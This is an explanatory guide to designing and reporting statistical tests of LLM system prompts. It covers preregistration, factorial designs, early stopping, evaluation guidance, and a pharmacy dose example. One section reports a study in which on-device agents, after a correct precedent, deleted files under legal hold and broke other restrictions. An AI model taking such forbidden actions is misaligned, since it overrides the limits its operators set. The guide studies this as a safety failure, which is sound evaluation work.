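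A simple way to record the test plan is a commit, a dated record of a set of files in version-control software. A private commit is weak evidence of when the plan was written, because its author can set the date. Publishing the plan is better. A developer who wants to keep the test prompts secret can publish a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

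The developer can still change the plan or explore the data further, but should label those results as unplanned. Registering the plan can't repair a bad design. If the plan specifies favourable test prompts, the result will be just as biased as it would be without a plan.

### A registered test of 13 on-device agents

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used many of these steps in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one task, the agent deletes old files but must keep any under a legal hold. They tested whether correctly deleting a file whose hold had been lifted made the agent more likely to delete a later file whose hold was still active.

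Each agent received two queues of ten items that differed only in the third item. In one queue it was a file whose hold had been lifted, and in the other it was an ordinary file. The seventh item was always restricted. Other tasks followed the same pattern with refunds and software packages. A program counted violations from the agent's tool calls, the structured commands that carry out actions, so no LLM judge had to interpret an answer's wording.

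The researchers fixed the design and analysis of each confirmatory test in a time-stamped commit before collecting its data. They also counted every episode in the first arm, including those in which the agent had not released the third item. If they had dropped those episodes, they would have been comparing a selected group with an unselected one. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Episodes per arm | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after an item whose restriction was lifted | p-value |
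|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1,536 | 84 | 813 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 192 | 1 | 45 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,536 | 0 | 17 | 0.0009 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,536 | 0 | 58 | 0.058 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 1,536 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |

The Gemma result shows why clusters matter. The researchers' significance test treats episodes from the same pair of queues as a cluster, and most of Gemma's 58 violations probably came from a few pairs. If all the episodes were independent, 58 violations against none would be overwhelming evidence. Qwen3.8-27B had far fewer violations but a much smaller p-value, presumably because its violations were spread over more pairs.

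Tian and colleagues say that one correct decision lowers the safe rate of all 13 models. The observed rate fell in all 13, but the p-values for Gemma and Seed-OSS are above 0.05, and ten of the 13 results pass a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests. The main results also show each model at whichever of up to three decoding settings gave the largest effect, which probably inflates some of the effects (the winner's curse). An appendix gives the results at one common setting. Another limitation is that two language models, rather than people, checked which items were restricted. These problems cast little doubt on the largest effects, such as Nemotron's rise from 5% to 53%.

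The researchers also tried adding an instruction to check each item's status. The instruction removed most of the effect in one experiment but not in a second, and it failed their check for over-refusal. A developer who ran only the first experiment could have announced that the instruction fixed the problem.

The researchers' own remedy was to retrain the agents. They tested whether retraining reduced ability or caused over-refusal, setting a separate margin of 4 or 5 points for each of three benchmarks. Every retrained model passed on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. The results for overall ability, which also include an instruction-following test, were mixed for three models the researchers evaluated together and inconclusive for another.

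### Separating the parts of a system prompt

If the full system prompt works, the developer may want to know which parts are responsible. Removing one part at a time can mislead, because two parts may do the same job. In a factorial design, the developer tests every combination. Suppose the system prompt contains a rule against stating doses and a set of worked examples, and the four versions have these violation rates:

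| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 16% |
| Rule | 12% | 10% |

The rule lowers violations by 8 points without the examples and by 6 points with them, or 7 on average. The examples lower violations by 4 points without the rule and by 2 with it, or 3 on average. The 2-point gap between the rule's two effects is called the interaction, and here it means that the effects of the rule and the examples partly overlap.

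Each average effect uses the results from all four versions, so running 59 test prompts on four versions measures the rule's effect about as precisely as running 118 on two, if the effects don't vary much between test prompts. Both designs take 236 runs, but the four-version design also measures the effect of the examples. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many test prompts as detecting an average effect of the same size.

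Tian and colleagues used the same logic to find out why their agents broke the rules. They took episodes in which the agent had released the item whose restriction was lifted, and changed only that action in the agent's history from a release to a skip. This made the agent more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit at an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. The effect of the earlier action therefore depended on how closely the two items resembled each other, which is an interaction.

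The number of versions doubles with each added component, so ten components would need 1,024 versions. A developer should therefore group the sentences of a system prompt into two or three components, and replace any component left out of a version with neutral text of the same length.

### Looking at the results early

Stopping a test as soon as the result is significant makes a false positive more likely. If a developer checks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time the p-value is below 0.05, a useless system prompt has about a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%.

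Sequential testing lets a developer stop a test early by using stricter significance thresholds. With one planned check halfway through, for example, the developer could stop if the p-value is below 0.005 and otherwise use a threshold of 0.048 at the end. This design needs only about 1% more test prompts than one with a fixed sample size. But a single comparison planned for 118 test prompts could stop after 59 only if the observed drop were at least about 14 points. If the true drop is 10 points, every test that stops early will therefore exaggerate it.

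Other methods let the developer check after every test prompt and stop whenever they like, but they require a higher threshold for declaring a difference. Kotawala reports that such a method roughly doubled the threshold in a reanalysis of leaderboard results and left one more pair of models unresolved. If the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.9, a test with a fixed number of prompts would need almost three times as many to keep 80% power. In the pharmacy's test, early stopping would mainly save labelling time, so one planned check is probably enough.

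A developer can extend a comparison until it has enough discordant pairs without raising the false-alarm rate of the exact test, as long as the labeller reports only how many there are so far and not which system they favour. This works because, if the system prompt has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either system, however many pairs there are.

### What official guidance asks for

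*Best Practice* (2026) gives third-party evaluators joint advice from the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union. It advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of test items, validate LLM judges against human labels on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. It also advises them to keep full logs with the model version, provider, settings and commit ID. It describes preregistration as best practice and recommends agreeing on the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before getting access to the model.

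For tuning, the network refers evaluators to a protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute and suggests separate sets of items for exploration (two to five items), tuning (70–80%) and the final evaluation (20–30%). At those proportions, the pharmacy would need 600 to 900 dose questions to have 180 for the final test. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and absolute size usually matters more. A developer with few test prompts should first set aside enough for the final test and tune on the rest.

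This guidance applies to the pharmacy only by analogy. It covers automated tests of what models can do, and excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which offers voluntary, preliminary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items and qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers want it to require several runs of each task, because an average can't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably. For the pharmacy, asking 180 different questions is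 still the better way to estimate a violation rate. The developer could then repeat the questions that produced violations to see which failures are consistent, as long as those extra runs stay out of the main comparison.

In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* introduced a second document, AI 800-3, which separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. NIST asks evaluators to say which measure they mean and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics. The pharmacy's claim is about all dose questions, so its interval has to include the uncertainty from testing only these 180.

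*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian ministry ISED, proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also proposes disclosing system prompts, settings, human checks on automatic scoring and conflicts of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not really be better.

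That conclusion is right for 83 and 87, but overlapping intervals are a poor test when both models answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 80 right and the other gets those same 80 right plus seven more. Their intervals overlap, yet McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.016. Evaluators should calculate an interval for the paired difference as well.

### What a small team can afford

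A small team may not be able to spend 55 hours testing one system prompt. The network acknowledges this problem but doesn't say which steps such teams should prioritize. The table gives one possible order for a test with 20 dose questions and three arms (the plain model, the one-line instruction and the full system prompt), using the same assumptions as the budget.

| Step | Extra cost | What it protects against |
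|---|---|---|
| Write and date the plan | 1 hour | Choosing the claim or analysis after seeing the results |
| Add the one-line instruction as a baseline | 20 runs, 40 cents | Crediting a long text with the effect of one sentence |
| Draw new test prompts at random | 1.4 hours | Favourable test prompts and the winner's curse |
| Have people label every dose output blind | 2.1 hours | Detector errors and lenient labelling |
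| Add 20 allowed requests | 1.4 hours | Severe over-refusal |
| Go from 20 to 180 dose questions | 28 hours | Random error |

The first five steps take about six hours and deal mainly with bias, which a larger test would not reduce. Only the last step requires substantial resources. A team with one day should therefore run a small, careful test and make a modest claim, rather than generate hundreds of convenient test prompts and score them with an unchecked detector.

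Twenty items is close to the smallest useful sample. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off based loosely on simulations. If the careful pilot gave the same counts as the pharmacy's first test, an honest announcement would read: "On 20 dose questions drawn at random from our chat logs, the plain model stated a dose 8 times and the prompted system 3 times. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 2-point increase in violations to a 48-point decrease, so we can't yet say the system prompt works."

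The pilot's three confirmed violations prove that the prompted system can still break the rule. Its seven discordant pairs help in planning the next test, although the true share of discordant pairs could be from 18% to 57%. Depending on that share, detecting a 10-point difference in a single comparison would take between 133 and 440 test prompts.

The pharmacy can't use the pilot to claim a 62% reduction or to say that usefulness hasn't suffered. It may still adopt the system prompt, because the best estimate is that it helps and the developer can withdraw it in minutes. Adopting it needs less evidence than telling customers the assistant is safer.
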